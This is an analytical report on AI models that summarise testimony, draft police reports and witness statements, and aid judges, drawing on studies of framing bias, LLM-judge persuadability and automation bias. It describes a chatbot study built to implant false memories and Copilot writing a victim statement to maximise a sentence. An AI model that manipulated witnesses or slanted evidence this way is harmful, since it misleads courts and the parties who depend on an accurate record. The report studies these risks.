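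The researchers picked reviews whose framing had changed drastically, so the experiment shows that a badly slanted summary can change decisions but doesn't establish that a typical one does. The shoppers also had little at stake and no opposing lawyer to point out what was missing. PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* reports a similar effect in a Yale study of people who use chatbots to learn about historical events. Neither experiment involved a judge or a legal record. Together with the mock-jury results on the order of evidence, the two experiments make an effect on judges likely enough to guard against, but they don't show how large it would be.

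### What steers a model towards one side

A judge's own prompt can settle the framing in advance, as Rodriguez's request for facts "showing how" a law had limited speech probably did. It would be convenient if a judge could prevent this by asking for a fair and accurate summary. The evidence for such general instructions is poor:

- Peters and Chin-Yee told some models to avoid inaccuracies. This nearly doubled the odds of an overly broad conclusion compared with a plain request for a summary.
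- Alessa and colleagues told a small Llama model that it was an "unbiased summarizer". Changes of tone fell from 21.9% to 21.0% for news interviews but rose from 14.5% to 15.2% for product reviews. The share of review summaries that leaned on the opening of the text rose from 7.0% to 22.9%.
- Belem and colleagues told models to preserve the meaning, invent nothing and keep the original level of certainty. For paraphrases of scientific findings, changes in certainty fell from 50.6% to 40.1%. The remaining errors went up and down about equally often.

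The last result is the most useful, but it would not help a party whose witness is among the 40%. Errors that cancel out across hundreds of sentences can still decide a case that depends on one sentence. Adjusting a model's settings is not an easy fix either. Peters and Chin-Yee found fewer broad conclusions when they set a model's randomness to zero, but Belem and colleagues found that changes in certainty were more frequent at the same setting.

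The volume of each side's filings could also matter, as Rodriguez suspected. Suppose a model summarises a file in pieces, writing one page for every thirty, and then summarises those summaries. If the customer's lawyers file 2,400 pages and the shop's lawyers file 600, the second round starts with 80 pages from the customer's side and 20 from the shop's. Unless someone corrects for this, the customer's lawyers gain emphasis by filing more paper.

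The skill of the advocate has had a more direct test. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, set up a simulated contest based on 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. They chose appeals on which the real judges had disagreed, so that good arguments were available on both sides. The contest worked as follows:

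1. Four models of differing ability acted as advocates and wrote arguments for both parties in every case.
2. The researchers randomly picked an argument for each party, always from two different advocates.
3. Twenty versions of models acting as judges read the same facts and the two arguments, and named a winner.

Each advocate argued for both sides, so a judge that ignored the quality of the arguments would have picked each advocate about half the time. Suttle and Lillis measured the departure from that:

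persuadability = difference between the two advocates' wins / (2 × number of contests)

If one advocate wins 71 of 100 contests and the other wins 29, persuadability is (71 − 29)/200, or 0.21. The stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of the time on average, depending on the judge. With the most persuadable judge, the strongest advocate beat the weakest more than 90% of the time. The Irish Times' *Research raises concerns about impact on justice systems of using AI* (2026), a report on the study's presentation in June, quotes the researchers' warning that parties with better lawyers or more powerful AI would have "a systematic advantage".

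As Suttle and Lillis say, a good judge should be open to argument. The result is worrying because the models also responded to things that shouldn't matter. Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the winner in 11% to 58% of contests, and in 11% to 18% for the large models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Two law graduates who compared pairs of arguments agreed with the model judges about the best advocate, but neither ranked GPT-4o last, whereas the model judges consistently did. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs.

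The number of points an advocate made had a small and inconsistent effect. Gemini 3 Pro tended to favour the advocate who made fewer arguments, while the Qwen models favoured the one who made more. This is some evidence against the fear that an advocate can win through volume, although the experiment didn't test filings as long as 2,400 pages.

A separate test measured the effect of one-sided argument. The models first decided a case on the facts alone, then decided it again after reading an argument for the side they had rejected. Depending on the version, they changed their answer in 7% to 93% of trials. The large models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were again the steadiest, at 7% to 19%. A court that uses a model in cases where one party has no lawyer, or never responds, should give these results more weight than those from the test with two advocates.

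Suttle and Lillis tested legal argument on undisputed facts, so they did not show that a skilled lawyer can slant a model's summary of testimony. They also had no human judges decide the same cases, and human judges respond to good advocacy too. Still, a model that drafts findings usually reads the parties' briefs along with the evidence, and each brief describes the facts in that side's preferred words. The simplest precaution is to have the model summarise the testimony before it reads the briefs.

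### People frame facts too

Defenders of model drafting can fairly reply that no human summary is free of framing. Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, studied one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles by journalists and by 27 AI systems. They estimate that the journalists used framing in about 53% of their summaries of political news and 31% of those on health and science. In one example, both summaries are compatible with the facts, but the human one lists the kinds of meat that a study found in South African burgers and sausages, while the model's describes a "growing scandal".

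But larger models, such as GPT-4 and the Claude and Llama models of that period, often framed more than the journalists did. Models also did worse than people in other comparisons. Peters and Chin-Yee found that model summaries of medical articles had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad conclusion compared with summaries written by experts for a medical journal's digest. Belem and colleagues found that certainty changed in 23.9% of human-written science news, compared with 44.3% to 75.3% when models rewrote the same findings as news. They warn that the comparison is loose because the journalists may have had other information and aims.

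None of these people were paralegals or law clerks, and all the comparisons involve news or science. Still, the results make it hard to assume that a model is more neutral than a careful person just because it has no stake in the case. A lawyer's summary may well be more slanted than either, but a judge can discount a known slant more easily than a model's, which can change with the prompt, the order of the documents and the product used.

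### Asking for both sides' accounts

One advantage of a model is that it can write a second account in seconds. A judge could ask for the strongest account the transcript supports for the customer, then one of the same length for the shop, each with line references. The judge could also ask for a list of where the two conflict and which questions nobody put to the witness. For the cleaner's testimony, this would produce something like the two opposite summaries and the open one. A judge who saw all three would almost certainly notice that the warning sign was out in one account and against the wall in the other.

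Asking for both parties' accounts should work better than asking for neutrality, because the model no longer has to decide what a neutral selection would be. But this argument rests on how the method works, and there is very little evidence for it. None of the experiments described here gave a model a contested record and asked for both accounts. *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (2025) comes nearest, because it studies how to summarise a side's perspective fairly. It found that automatic measures of coverage don't reliably detect unfaithful statements, nor do measures of faithfulness reliably detect poor coverage. A court that tried paired accounts would therefore have to check each account for both faithfulness and coverage.

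Paired accounts should be tested before anyone relies on them, because a rule that sounds fair can have side effects that are hard to predict from its wording. Alessa and colleagues tried a related method, giving the beginning, middle and end of each text an equal share of the summary, much as paired accounts would give each party an equal share. With a small Llama model, the summaries matched the source as a whole more closely, but the proportion that favoured the beginning over the middle rose from 7.0% to 15.1%.

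Paired accounts can also fail in ways that a judge wouldn't notice from reading them. The two accounts may agree only because the search missed the same testimony for both. The model may also write one side's case better than the other's. Mock jurors seemed to punish the defence more for a weak story than for offering none, so a weak account of the shop's case could hurt the shop more than a single summary would.

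Giving both parties' accounts equal length can be misleading when the evidence is lopsided. If five witnesses saw the sign lying flat and one thinks it was upright, two 150-word accounts will make the point look evenly balanced. The judge can reduce this problem by asking for the number of witnesses behind each claim and by letting an account stop early when it runs out of support. Someone who first reads about the customer on the floor may still see the case differently from someone who first reads about the cleaner and his mop, so it would be sensible to vary which party's account comes first.

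## When the model's text becomes the record

A judge or the losing side's lawyer can check a summary of a deposition against the transcript, but if a model wrote the earliest surviving account, they have no earlier record to check it against.

In an English court, the shop assistant would give most of her evidence in a written statement. Suppose she types a draft at home: "Quarter past two, maybe. I told Dan, or I was going to tell him." She asks ChatGPT to make it sound more professional, signs the result and deletes her draft. The statement now reads, "At approximately 2:15 p.m. I observed water on the floor and informed my manager." The only trace of her doubt is in her memory, which she will probably refresh before the trial by rereading the statement.

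Rereading a statement drafted by a model may change what a witness remembers. The law firm Dechert warns that an honest witness may unconsciously change their account to match a "stronger" version of events. In a 2024 experiment by Samantha Chan, Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues, 200 people watched a security video of a robbery and then answered questions about it, some of them misleading. A chatbot that reinforced people's wrong answers produced about 1.7 times as many false memories as a written questionnaire with the same misleading questions. The researchers designed the chatbot to mislead, so the experiment doesn't measure how often ordinary editing has this effect.

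### From body camera to police report

Most American defendants plead guilty before any witness testifies, so the prosecutor, the defence lawyer and the judge may know an incident mainly from the police report. Axon, which makes Tasers and body cameras, launched a tool called Draft One in 2024 to help officers write these reports. It works in three steps:

1. Software transcribes the audio from the officer's body camera.
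2. A language model turns the transcript into a narrative and leaves bracketed gaps for details that it needs from the officer.
3. The officer fills in or deletes the gaps, corrects the text and confirms that it is accurate.

The officer remains responsible for the complete report, according to Police Magazine's *Axon's Report Generator* (2024). A department can also have the software insert obvious mistakes in drafts to catch officers who don't read them. But the model works from sound, so it can't describe a hand moving towards a pocket unless somebody mentioned it. The officer has to add what he saw, which is often what justified the stop or the use of force.

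An Associated Press story in Fortune (2024) describes Matt Gilmore, an Oklahoma City police sergeant, using Draft One to draft a report after he and his dog had searched for suspects for nearly an hour. He would normally have spent another 30 to 45 minutes writing it. Another officer had mentioned the colour of the car the suspects had run from, and the draft included it, though Gilmore didn't remember hearing it.

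A more complete report is a benefit. But once Gilmore signs it, the colour appears as part of his own account, and by the time of a trial he may sincerely believe he remembers it. Two officers whose drafts drew on the same radio traffic could also seem to confirm each other when neither had noticed the car.

Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, an American law professor, told the Associated Press that the ease of the technology might make officers less careful with their writing, and that in minor cases the report may be the only account a judge sees. Axon replied that it had turned down the model's "creativity" to stop it embellishing, and that officers must still stand behind what they submit. Turning down randomness is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because it didn't stop the models that Belem and colleagues tested from dropping hedges. Making officers responsible for the report is a safeguard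 that depends on how carefully they check it.

It is hard to find out how carefully officers check the drafts, because Draft One, as Axon sold it in 2025, didn't keep the original. EFF, a digital rights group that campaigns against AI-written police reports, argues that Axon deliberately built the product to obscure which parts the officer wrote. An Axon product manager said instead that storing drafts would create "disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. That explanation largely supports the critics, since prosecutors have to disclose material that might help the defence.

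Some prosecutors have refused these reports. In September 2024 the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told police it would not accept narratives written with the help of AI. It had seen an otherwise excellent report that mentioned an officer who wasn't at the scene. After prosecutors in Oklahoma City urged caution, police there used Draft One only for minor incidents that didn't lead to an arrest.

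### Whether the drafts save time or improve reports

Police departments and Axon have reported large time savings from Draft One. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reports that officers in Fort Collins, Colorado, took an average of eight minutes per report with Draft One and 23 without it. In Campbell, California, officers said it had saved them about 50 hours in the first month. Axon (2025) put the total at 2.2 million minutes over more than 100,000 reports, based on surveys of users. That is up to 22 minutes per report, nearly as long as Fort Collins officers took to write one without Draft One. It seems more likely that many officers overestimated the saving than that their departments have longer reports.

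*No Man's Hand* (2024) reports the best test of whether Draft One saves time, a preregistered randomised trial in which 85 officers in Manchester, New Hampshire, wrote 755 reports with or without the tool. It made no significant difference to how long the reports took to write. The result comes from one department and an early version of the product, so newer versions may do better. Still, a randomised comparison is better evidence than a survey, or than averages from a department where officers could have reserved the tool for simple incidents.

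Anchorage's police dropped Draft One after a three-month trial. The deputy chief, whom EFF quotes, had hoped the tool would save significant time but found that it didn't, partly because officers had to review its drafts. English judges face the same problem when they must read the documents behind a summary. Officers save the most time when they check the drafts least, so a department that judges the tool by minutes saved will reward less checking.

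There is less evidence about quality. Axon asked 24 outside experts to rate ten narratives each without knowing which ones Draft One had helped to write. According to Axon, two experts read each narrative, so there were 120 narratives in all. Axon's *Examining Quality and Bias* (2024) reports that the Draft One narratives scored significantly better on terminology and coherence, and about the same on completeness, neutrality and objectivity.

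A company's study of its own product deserves some suspicion, but the more serious problem is that the five qualities didn't include agreement with the recording. Coherence is also a doubtful advantage in a police report, because an account that is easier to follow could make a weak case look stronger, as with Pennington and Hastie's mock jurors.

Axon also looked for racial bias and found no significant difference between races in mistakes, omissions or incriminating words. This is mildly reassuring, but a court can't work out from a comparison between groups how many mistakes there were.

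In a later study, 92 senior officers with an average of 22 years' experience of approving reports reviewed 80 reports, including 20 that officers had drafted with Draft One. The ACLU, a civil liberties group critical of these tools, cites the study as evidence that their benefits may be illusory. It also cites customer complaints that Draft One does worse with long interviews, car chases, traffic accidents and background noise such as radio chatter. Incidents like these often lead to serious charges, so a department can't assume that results from quiet calls will apply to them.

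### What California and Utah require

California has done the most to preserve evidence of who wrote what. Its governor signed SB 524 in October 2025, and the law took effect in January 2026. Under the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws, a police agency that uses AI for an official report must identify the report as AI-assisted and keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the report. The officer must sign to confirm that they reviewed the contents and that the facts are true. Gov1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing* adds that the disclosure must appear on every page and that departments must keep an audit trail identifying who used the software and which footage it drew on.

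Utah passed a simpler law earlier in 2025. Reports there must disclose that AI wrote some of the text, and the author must certify that they checked it for accuracy, but the police don't have to keep the draft. A defence lawyer can therefore find out that a model helped write a report, but not which sentences it wrote.

EFF supported the California law because a saved draft lets judges and defence lawyers see which parts the software wrote. If an officer changed nothing in a three-page draft, a lawyer can ask how closely he read it. If he added the only sentence that justified the search and nothing on the audio supports it, the lawyer can ask why. Under the California Legislature's *SB 524* (2025), a draft also doesn't count as the officer's official statement. That seems fair, because otherwise a lawyer could accuse an officer of changing his story when he had only corrected the software's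 mistake.

However, the draft can't show what the software misheard. If a suspect said "I didn't hit him" and the transcript dropped the "n't", the draft and the signed report would match, and only the recording would expose the mistake. SB 524 requires an agency to identify the footage, but that doesn't oblige the agency to keep it. If a department deletes the video after two years and keeps the report for twenty, someone who challenges a conviction later will have two documents with the same error.

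The law also seems to exclude an officer who types a few notes into ChatGPT. Its definition, as given in GovBuddy's *SB 524*, covers systems that draft police narratives from camera footage or an officer's dictation. Yet a few notes give the model less information, so it has to make up more of the narrative. In November 2025, Sara Ellis, a federal judge in Chicago, noted that body-camera video showed an immigration agent asking ChatGPT to compile a report from a brief description and several images. She thought this might help explain why agents' reports didn't match the footage.

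### Four English cases from 2026

English courts dealt with several AI-assisted statements in 2026. They managed best when an original had survived.

| Case | What the AI produced | What the court had to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| *Godwin v Godwin* | Edited versions of two witness statements | No first drafts |
| *M v F* | A witness statement | The witness's unclear account of how she or he had used the tool |
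| *R v FGD* | Practice questions and suggested answers | The complete exchange, and an earlier recorded interview |
| *R v Gibson* | A victim's statement | The interview transcript, and the officer's instructions |

*Godwin* was a dispute over what should happen to a dead man's body, in which both sides represented themselves. The defendant and his former wife said they had used a "digital assistant", meaning ChatGPT, for grammar, spelling and presentation, and insisted that it hadn't added, removed or rearranged a word. According to Doughty Street Chambers' *The Dangers of Using AI to Assist with Witness Statements*, the judge doubted this partly because people don't normally call an AI tool a "digital assistant". The phrase might have come from ChatGPT, or the defendant might have wanted to hide his use of it.

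The judge couldn't be sure that the statements were in the two witnesses' own words, so treated their evidence cautiously. The witnesses' first drafts could have settled the question in a few minutes. If they were telling the truth, they lost credibility because they hadn't produced those drafts.

*M v F* was a family case in which a mother accused a father of rape and abuse. Doughty Street Chambers' *38 UK cases involving hallucinations (AI or otherwise)* reports that lawyers questioned a witness in detail about how AI had helped with a statement. The judge still couldn't work out how it had been used, and was careful about how much weight to give the statement. This uncertainty may be the more common problem, because someone who has accepted a dozen suggestions from a chatbot over several evenings may honestly not know which words were theirs.

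The AI statement didn't decide the case alone. Parklane Plowden's *Avaia Williams Secures Findings of Fabricated Rape and Sexual Coercion Allegations* (2026), a report from the chambers of the father's barrister, says the court found the allegations false after four days of evidence. It also mentions a second unreliable statement, which a solicitor had substantially edited without the witness fully understanding it, so a human drafter had caused much the same problem as the software.

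In *FGD*, a rape complainant had used AI to practise for cross-examination. The AI wrote questions and suggested answers, which counts as witness coaching, which English law forbids. The trial judge stopped the case because he thought the defendant could no longer have a fair trial. *UK trial halts over witness' AI use* (So, 2026) reports that the Court of Appeal disagreed and ordered a retrial. Lady Justice May observed that people usually coach witnesses in private, so nobody can find out what they suggested. Here the jury could read everything the AI had written, and police had recorded the complainant's main evidence soon after she reported the incident.

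In *Gibson*, a police officer uploaded a victim's interview to Microsoft Copilot and asked for a statement about how the crime had affected her that would secure the highest sentence and "make a judge or reader weep". Dolan and Hill (2026), in *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal*, report that the sentencing judge recognised the result as rhetoric. He relied only on facts the victim had given in interview, such as her fear that the attacker meant to kill her. The Court of Appeal called the officer's conduct "deplorable" but left the sentence unchanged, because it was satisfied that the AI text hadn't increased it.

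The officer's request was unusually crude. A politer one, such as "make this clear and compelling", might have produced a statement that the judge didn't recognise as advocacy. With the interview transcript, the defence could still have found the changes.

### Asking witnesses to declare that AI didn't shape their words

In *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (February 2026), a working group of the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, suggested that lawyers who help to prepare a witness statement for trial should declare that AI hasn't generated its content. Generating content would include "altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing the witness's evidence." Transcription would remain acceptable. For pleadings and written arguments, the group thought it enough for a named lawyer to take responsibility.

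Respondents to the consultation disagreed about whether witness statements needed a new rule. Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council consultation highlights concerns over use of AI* reports that some feared AI could reshape evidence in ways that aren't immediately apparent. The working group asked whether cross-examination and the witness's signed statement of truth might already be enough. These safeguards would help the shop assistant's opponents only if she still remembered her doubt and admitted it, and a lawyer who had never seen her first draft wouldn't know to ask about it.

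The council published its final report at the end of October and kept the declaration but changed its wording. A witness of fact would have to declare that no AI tool has "generated or influenced" the statement's substantive content, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026). Expert witnesses may use AI for content if they explain how. Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* reports 15 recommendations, including one for a practice direction, which is a set of detailed court rules. The declaration is still a proposal because another committee would have to write those rules.

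The October wording focuses on the result rather than the use of the tool, which spares a witness who only corrected her spelling. But it is less clear than the February version. If ChatGPT turns "quarter past two, maybe" into "approximately 2:15 p.m.", it has clearly rephrased the evidence, but whether it has influenced the substance is arguable, and the shop assistant might say in good faith that it hasn't. Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reports that lawyers are unsure what "influencing" covers and think even routine preparation could count.

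New South Wales has had a stricter rule since February 2025. An affidavit or witness statement must state that AI was not used to generate its content, and the practice note also forbids using AI to strengthen, dilute or rephrase a witness's evidence. The English group borrowed much of this language in February. The New South Wales rule also covers statements made for purposes other than trial, which makes sense because a judge may freeze a company's assets or remove a child from home on written evidence alone. A lawyer may ask the court's permission to use AI for an exhibit, but only in exceptional cases.

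Both approaches depend heavily on honesty. The barrister who commented on *Godwin* for Doughty Street Chambers doubts that people or software can reliably tell whether AI wrote a document, unless someone admits it or leaves evidence. He also expects arguments about AI to become expensive disputes of their own. A declaration will deter careful witnesses and give courts a reason to punish liars, but it won't recover the witness's original words.

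The Civil Justice Council observed in February that AI-assisted statements could mislead unless lawyers had to keep the notes or audio of the interview. A duty to keep them would be more useful than the declaration. If the shop assistant's solicitor had recorded her saying "or I was going to tell him", it would matter much less who or what typed the statement.

### Asylum interviews and social workers' notes

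Officials also use models to condense interviews with people who often have no lawyer present. The UK Home Office, which decides asylum claims, tested a tool in 2024 that summarised interview transcripts for its caseworkers. In an evaluation published in 2025, the department reported that caseworkers saved an average of 23 minutes per case. It removed 9% of the summaries from the pilot because they were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript.

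The 9% that newspapers and campaigners have quoted is a poor measure of the error rate. It combines two faults, and a summary with one of them, missing references, may still be accurate. It also counts whole summaries, so one with a single wrong date would count the same as one with ten. It can include only faults that somebody noticed, so a summary that left out the reason a woman gave for fleeing would have counted as a success if nobody compared it with the interview. The saving of 23 minutes is also hard to interpret, because the department had removed the summaries that would have needed the most correction.

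An asylum interview summary is in principle safer than a witness statement edited by ChatGPT, because the transcript survives, but a claimant who doesn't know that a caseworker relied on the summary has no reason to look for mistakes in it. Unnoticed mistakes are a serious risk because caseworkers often reject claims for inconsistency. If the summary changes "perhaps in March" to "in March", a claimant who later says April can seem to be lying.

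Social workers use similar tools to record visits and write up notes, which may later become evidence in a family court. In research published in February 2026 by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, social workers from 17 councils described benefits such as paying attention to people instead of typing. But one said that a tool had indicated suicidal thoughts when the client had never mentioned any. Interviews like these can't establish how often such errors happen, but they suggest how much damage one could do. Other professionals copy a note like that from file to file, and a parent may find it years later in a court bundle, when the council may already have deleted the audio.

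### People's drafts, and what they leave behind

Supporters of these tools can fairly object that documents written by people were never neutral. Police officers in England commonly write statements for witnesses, sometimes after a telephone call, and lawyers may suggest facts that a witness has left out. Dolan and Hill consider this proper as long as the contents are the witness's own uninfluenced evidence. They also cite *JD Wetherspoon v Harris* (2013), in which the judge complained that lawyers were filling witness statements with argument. Kate Chatfield, who leads California's public defender association, made a similar complaint about the police in a state Senate press release supporting SB 524, saying that police narratives too often "become the default truth".

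On this view, a model could leave the court better informed than before. An officer who once wrote from memory would now start from a recording, and a defence lawyer in California could compare the recording, the first draft and the signed report. No one can make that comparison with early versions that existed only in an officer's head. *FGD* shows the same advantage, because the jury would see all of the AI's coaching, whereas a friend who coached the complainant in conversation would have left no record.

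But most of that benefit comes from the recording, so a court could get it without a model. The model helps only if its drafts match the recording more closely than officers' own reports do. Existing studies of writing speed and readability don't answer that question. Researchers could test it by having officers write up the same filmed incidents with and without Draft One, then counting errors and omissions against the footage.

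Starting from the recording also has a drawback, because the officer's independent memory has some value. If an officer writes that he smelled cannabis but says nothing about it on the audio, a court learns something from the difference. If he reads a draft based on the recording first, that difference may disappear. A department could ask officers to write or dictate a few lines from memory before they open the draft, and keep both. That would take a few minutes and reduce whatever time the tool saves.

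Keeping everything also burdens witnesses. In *FGD*, the AI exchange came to light only after what the court called a "broad and intrusive" examination of the complainant's phone. The law firm Reed Smith warns in *(A)I believe that the facts stated in this witness statement are true* that using AI may expose witnesses to wider searches. A rule that gives the other side every chatbot conversation could deter people from reporting crimes. It would be more reasonable to keep the interview recording, the first draft and the instructions given to the model for that statement, without searching the rest of the phone.

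Even a complete set of originals helps only if someone has time to review them. A public defender with a hundred open cases can't watch an hour of video for each one, and a client in jail may accept a plea deal before anyone has watched it. Linking each sentence of a report to the moment in the recording that supports it would at least let the lawyer check the two or three sentences the charge depends on.

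## What oversight would be enough

Saved drafts and recordings are useful only if someone compares them, and most courts expect the judge to do it. English judges must verify every AI output they use in judicial work, and Learned Hand presents its drafts as checkable by a judge. Whether this is enough depends on how far a draft shifts the judge's view and how many of its mistakes a careful reader notices. Researchers have studied both questions, but mostly with sums of money, X-rays and medical notes rather than testimony.

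### How a draft affects the judge who checks it

Judges seem to be as open to anchoring as other people. In *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich gave 167 federal magistrate judges short problems testing for five common errors of judgment. One problem described a badly injured man and asked how much compensation he should get. Some of the judges first had to rule on a meritless motion arguing that the claim was worth less than the $75,000 minimum for a federal court. They awarded an average of $882,000, while judges who never saw the motion awarded an average of $1,249,000.

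In *Anchoring's Absurd Influence on Judging*, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2026) used a street address as the anchor. The number was irrelevant to the decision, but it influenced the 563 judges who took part.

Both results concern numbers, so they apply only loosely to a factual narrative, though narratives contain numbers too. If a judge reads 2:15 first, the shop assistant's correction to 2:35 may look like a witness backing away from the truth. The 2001 study also tested framing and found judges somewhat less susceptible than other people, but that test involved settlement offers rather than summaries of evidence.

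Anchors are hard to undo. Rachlinski and his co-authors write on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, that a second, opposing number doesn't help, because people tend to focus on one of the two. They are more hopeful about avoiding exposure to the anchor. Their view is a reason to be less optimistic about asking a model for both sides' accounts, since a judge may keep the first one, and to favor reading the evidence before any summary of it.

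Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, may be a bigger problem. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

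A real product would probably be wrong less often than 12 times in 40, and rating an X-ray is a different skill from reading a transcript. But the radiologists could see the image the whole time, while a judge who doubts a sentence in a summary has to find the testimony. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, automation bias increases as outputs become harder to check independently. The same review cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, but incorrect advice left them less accurate than no advice. A court therefore learns little about whether its oversight works from the many cases in which the draft was right.

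Evidence from real courts is more reassuring. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on risk scores, which predict whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. Judges often override these scores, which have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. But a judge can compare a risk score with an opinion formed from the file, while a summary supplies the material for that opinion. An override also doesn't prove that the judge spotted an error, and the review found limited evidence on when overrides make decisions better or worse.

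### How many mistakes readers find

Some of the closest evidence on catching errors comes from medicine, where doctors already check model-written notes. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, six physicians used a model's drafts to write notes for patients leaving hospital. An audit of 50 drafts found one invention, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the physicians deleted it, but the least experienced one left it in.

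The audit also found six omissions. When the same physicians wrote up those cases without AI, 21 of the 36 notes left out the same item. The researchers take this to mean that the missing items were fairly unimportant, which may well be right. The result also means that a physician who checked the draft would often not have noticed the gap.

Human review can help a great deal when mistakes are visible on the page. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The paper also warns that omissions may be particularly hard to find.

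Readers also forgive a false sentence in an otherwise good summary. *Averaging Bias* (2026) had five model graders check summaries that people had labelled faithful. All five flagged at least one sentence in 2% to 40% of the summaries, depending on which of four collections they came from. The researchers read a sample of the flagged sentences and confirmed that some were real errors, including overstatements and claims attributed to the wrong source. A judge would therefore probably do better by checking each sentence separately than by asking whether the draft seems right overall.

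Judges look for the mistakes that have embarrassed their colleagues. At a conference in autumn 2026, Willie Epps, a federal judge in Missouri, said he now reviews his clerks' drafts far more critically because they use AI. *Insights from The Judicial Perspective on AI and Legal Technology* (Pemberton, 2026) reports that Epps wants to be sure every citation is accurate, and that he has seen the headlines about judges who let mistakes through. This habit is sensible, but few people would notice if a ruling left out Dan's trip to the bank, so that omission won't make headlines.

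A court could also have a second model check the first one's draft. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested this idea by planting 177 errors in astrophysics papers and 180 in machine-learning papers. Strong general models found roughly 53% to 72% of them, depending on the model and its setup. In one test, GPT-5.5 caught 22% of one type of error and 80% of another. Two open models tuned for reviewing machine-learning papers found fewer than 3%. A second model is cheap enough to be worth running, but the court would need to know which errors it tends to miss.

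### What a spot check can find

Suppose the ten-page summary of the shop assistant's deposition makes 200 separate claims, and four of them are wrong. A busy judge picks 30 claims at random and compares each one with the transcript. The chance that the sample contains none of the four is:

(170/200) × (169/199) × (168/198) × (167/197) ≈ 0.52

The first fraction is the chance that one wrong claim is among the 170 that the judge doesn't check. The others are the chances that the second, third and fourth are there too. So about 52% of the time the judge finds no wrong claims, and may then trust the summary more than before. If the judge recognises only 70% of the wrong claims among those checked, the chance of finding none rises to about 64%.

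The judge would have to check 105 claims to have a 95% chance of picking at least one of the four serious mistakes. A sample that large would include all four only about 7% of the time, so a judge who finds one should check the rest of the summary and not just correct that sentence.

Checking every claim in the summary cannot reveal a missing "or I was going to tell him." To find omissions, the judge has to start from the transcript and ask whether the summary leaves out anything important. Random sampling works badly for this too. If the summary has dropped something important from four of the transcript's 250 pages, a judge who reads 30 random pages will miss all four about 60% of the time. A better method is to list the few facts on which the case depends and read everything the witnesses said about each.

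### What checking costs

At the usual rate of 25 pages an hour, a person needs ten hours to summarise this deposition. Suppose a checker takes a minute and a half to find and read the lines behind one claim, and a minute to read a page of transcript. These speeds are guesses, but a court could easily time both.

| What the checker does | Time taken | Time saved out of ten hours |
|---|---|---|
| Checks 30 claims | 45 minutes | 9 hours 15 minutes |
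| Checks all 200 claims | 5 hours | 5 hours |
| Reads the transcript and checks all 200 claims | 9 hours 10 minutes | 50 minutes |

Someone who had just read the transcript would probably check the claims faster. At half a minute per claim, the whole job would take just under six hours and save about four hours. But a judge who would otherwise have received a clerk's summary would lose time by spending six hours on a model's.

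Studies in medicine suggest that reviewing AI drafts takes substantial time. In one simulation that *For the record* cites, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In the studies done in real clinics, nearly all the drafts needed editing and the measured time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt that the tool had reduced their burden.

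### Making errors easier to see

Pinpoint citations make checking easier and work well for catching wrong details. One AI summary in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* changed a patient's heart-valve disease from "moderate" to "severe", an error a doctor could catch by looking at the original note. Citations are less useful for catching doubts that the draft left out, unless the checker also considers whether the cited lines are enough to support the claim, as the deposition prototype does. They may also reassure people who never open them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explaining an AI's output to people doesn't reliably reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations.

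Reading the record before the summary protects against omissions and anchoring, but it saves the least time. When the parties agree on which facts they dispute, the judge could save more time by reading all the testimony on those facts first and using the summary for everything else. In the supermarket case, the judge would read what each witness said about the water, the warning and the sign, but not forty pages on the shop's staffing.

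A list of gaps and conflicts requires the drafter to identify what the evidence leaves unsettled. Here it would include the two times for the first sighting, the doubt about whether Dan heard a warning, and the sign that somebody moved. The list should help guard against accounts that merge two witnesses or sound too certain. A model can list only the conflicts it has detected, so ordinary software should add a second list of every file the model couldn't open and every page that the summary doesn't cite. The page about Dan's trip to the bank would be on that second list, which would be long, but a lawyer who knew the case could scan it quickly.

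### Letting the parties correct the summary

The parties usually know the record better than the judge, and each has a strong incentive to find mistakes that hurt its case. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit body that administers private arbitrations, has built their corrections into a service called the AI Arbitrator. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) apply only to disputes between two parties who have both agreed to use it. Together with the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, a guide to the service, they set out these steps:

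1. Each side submits its arguments and documents.
2. The AI summarises them and prepares a timeline. Both sides can comment on the summaries.
3. The AI analyses the key issues and drafts an award with brief reasons.
4. A human arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites the draft, and signs the award.

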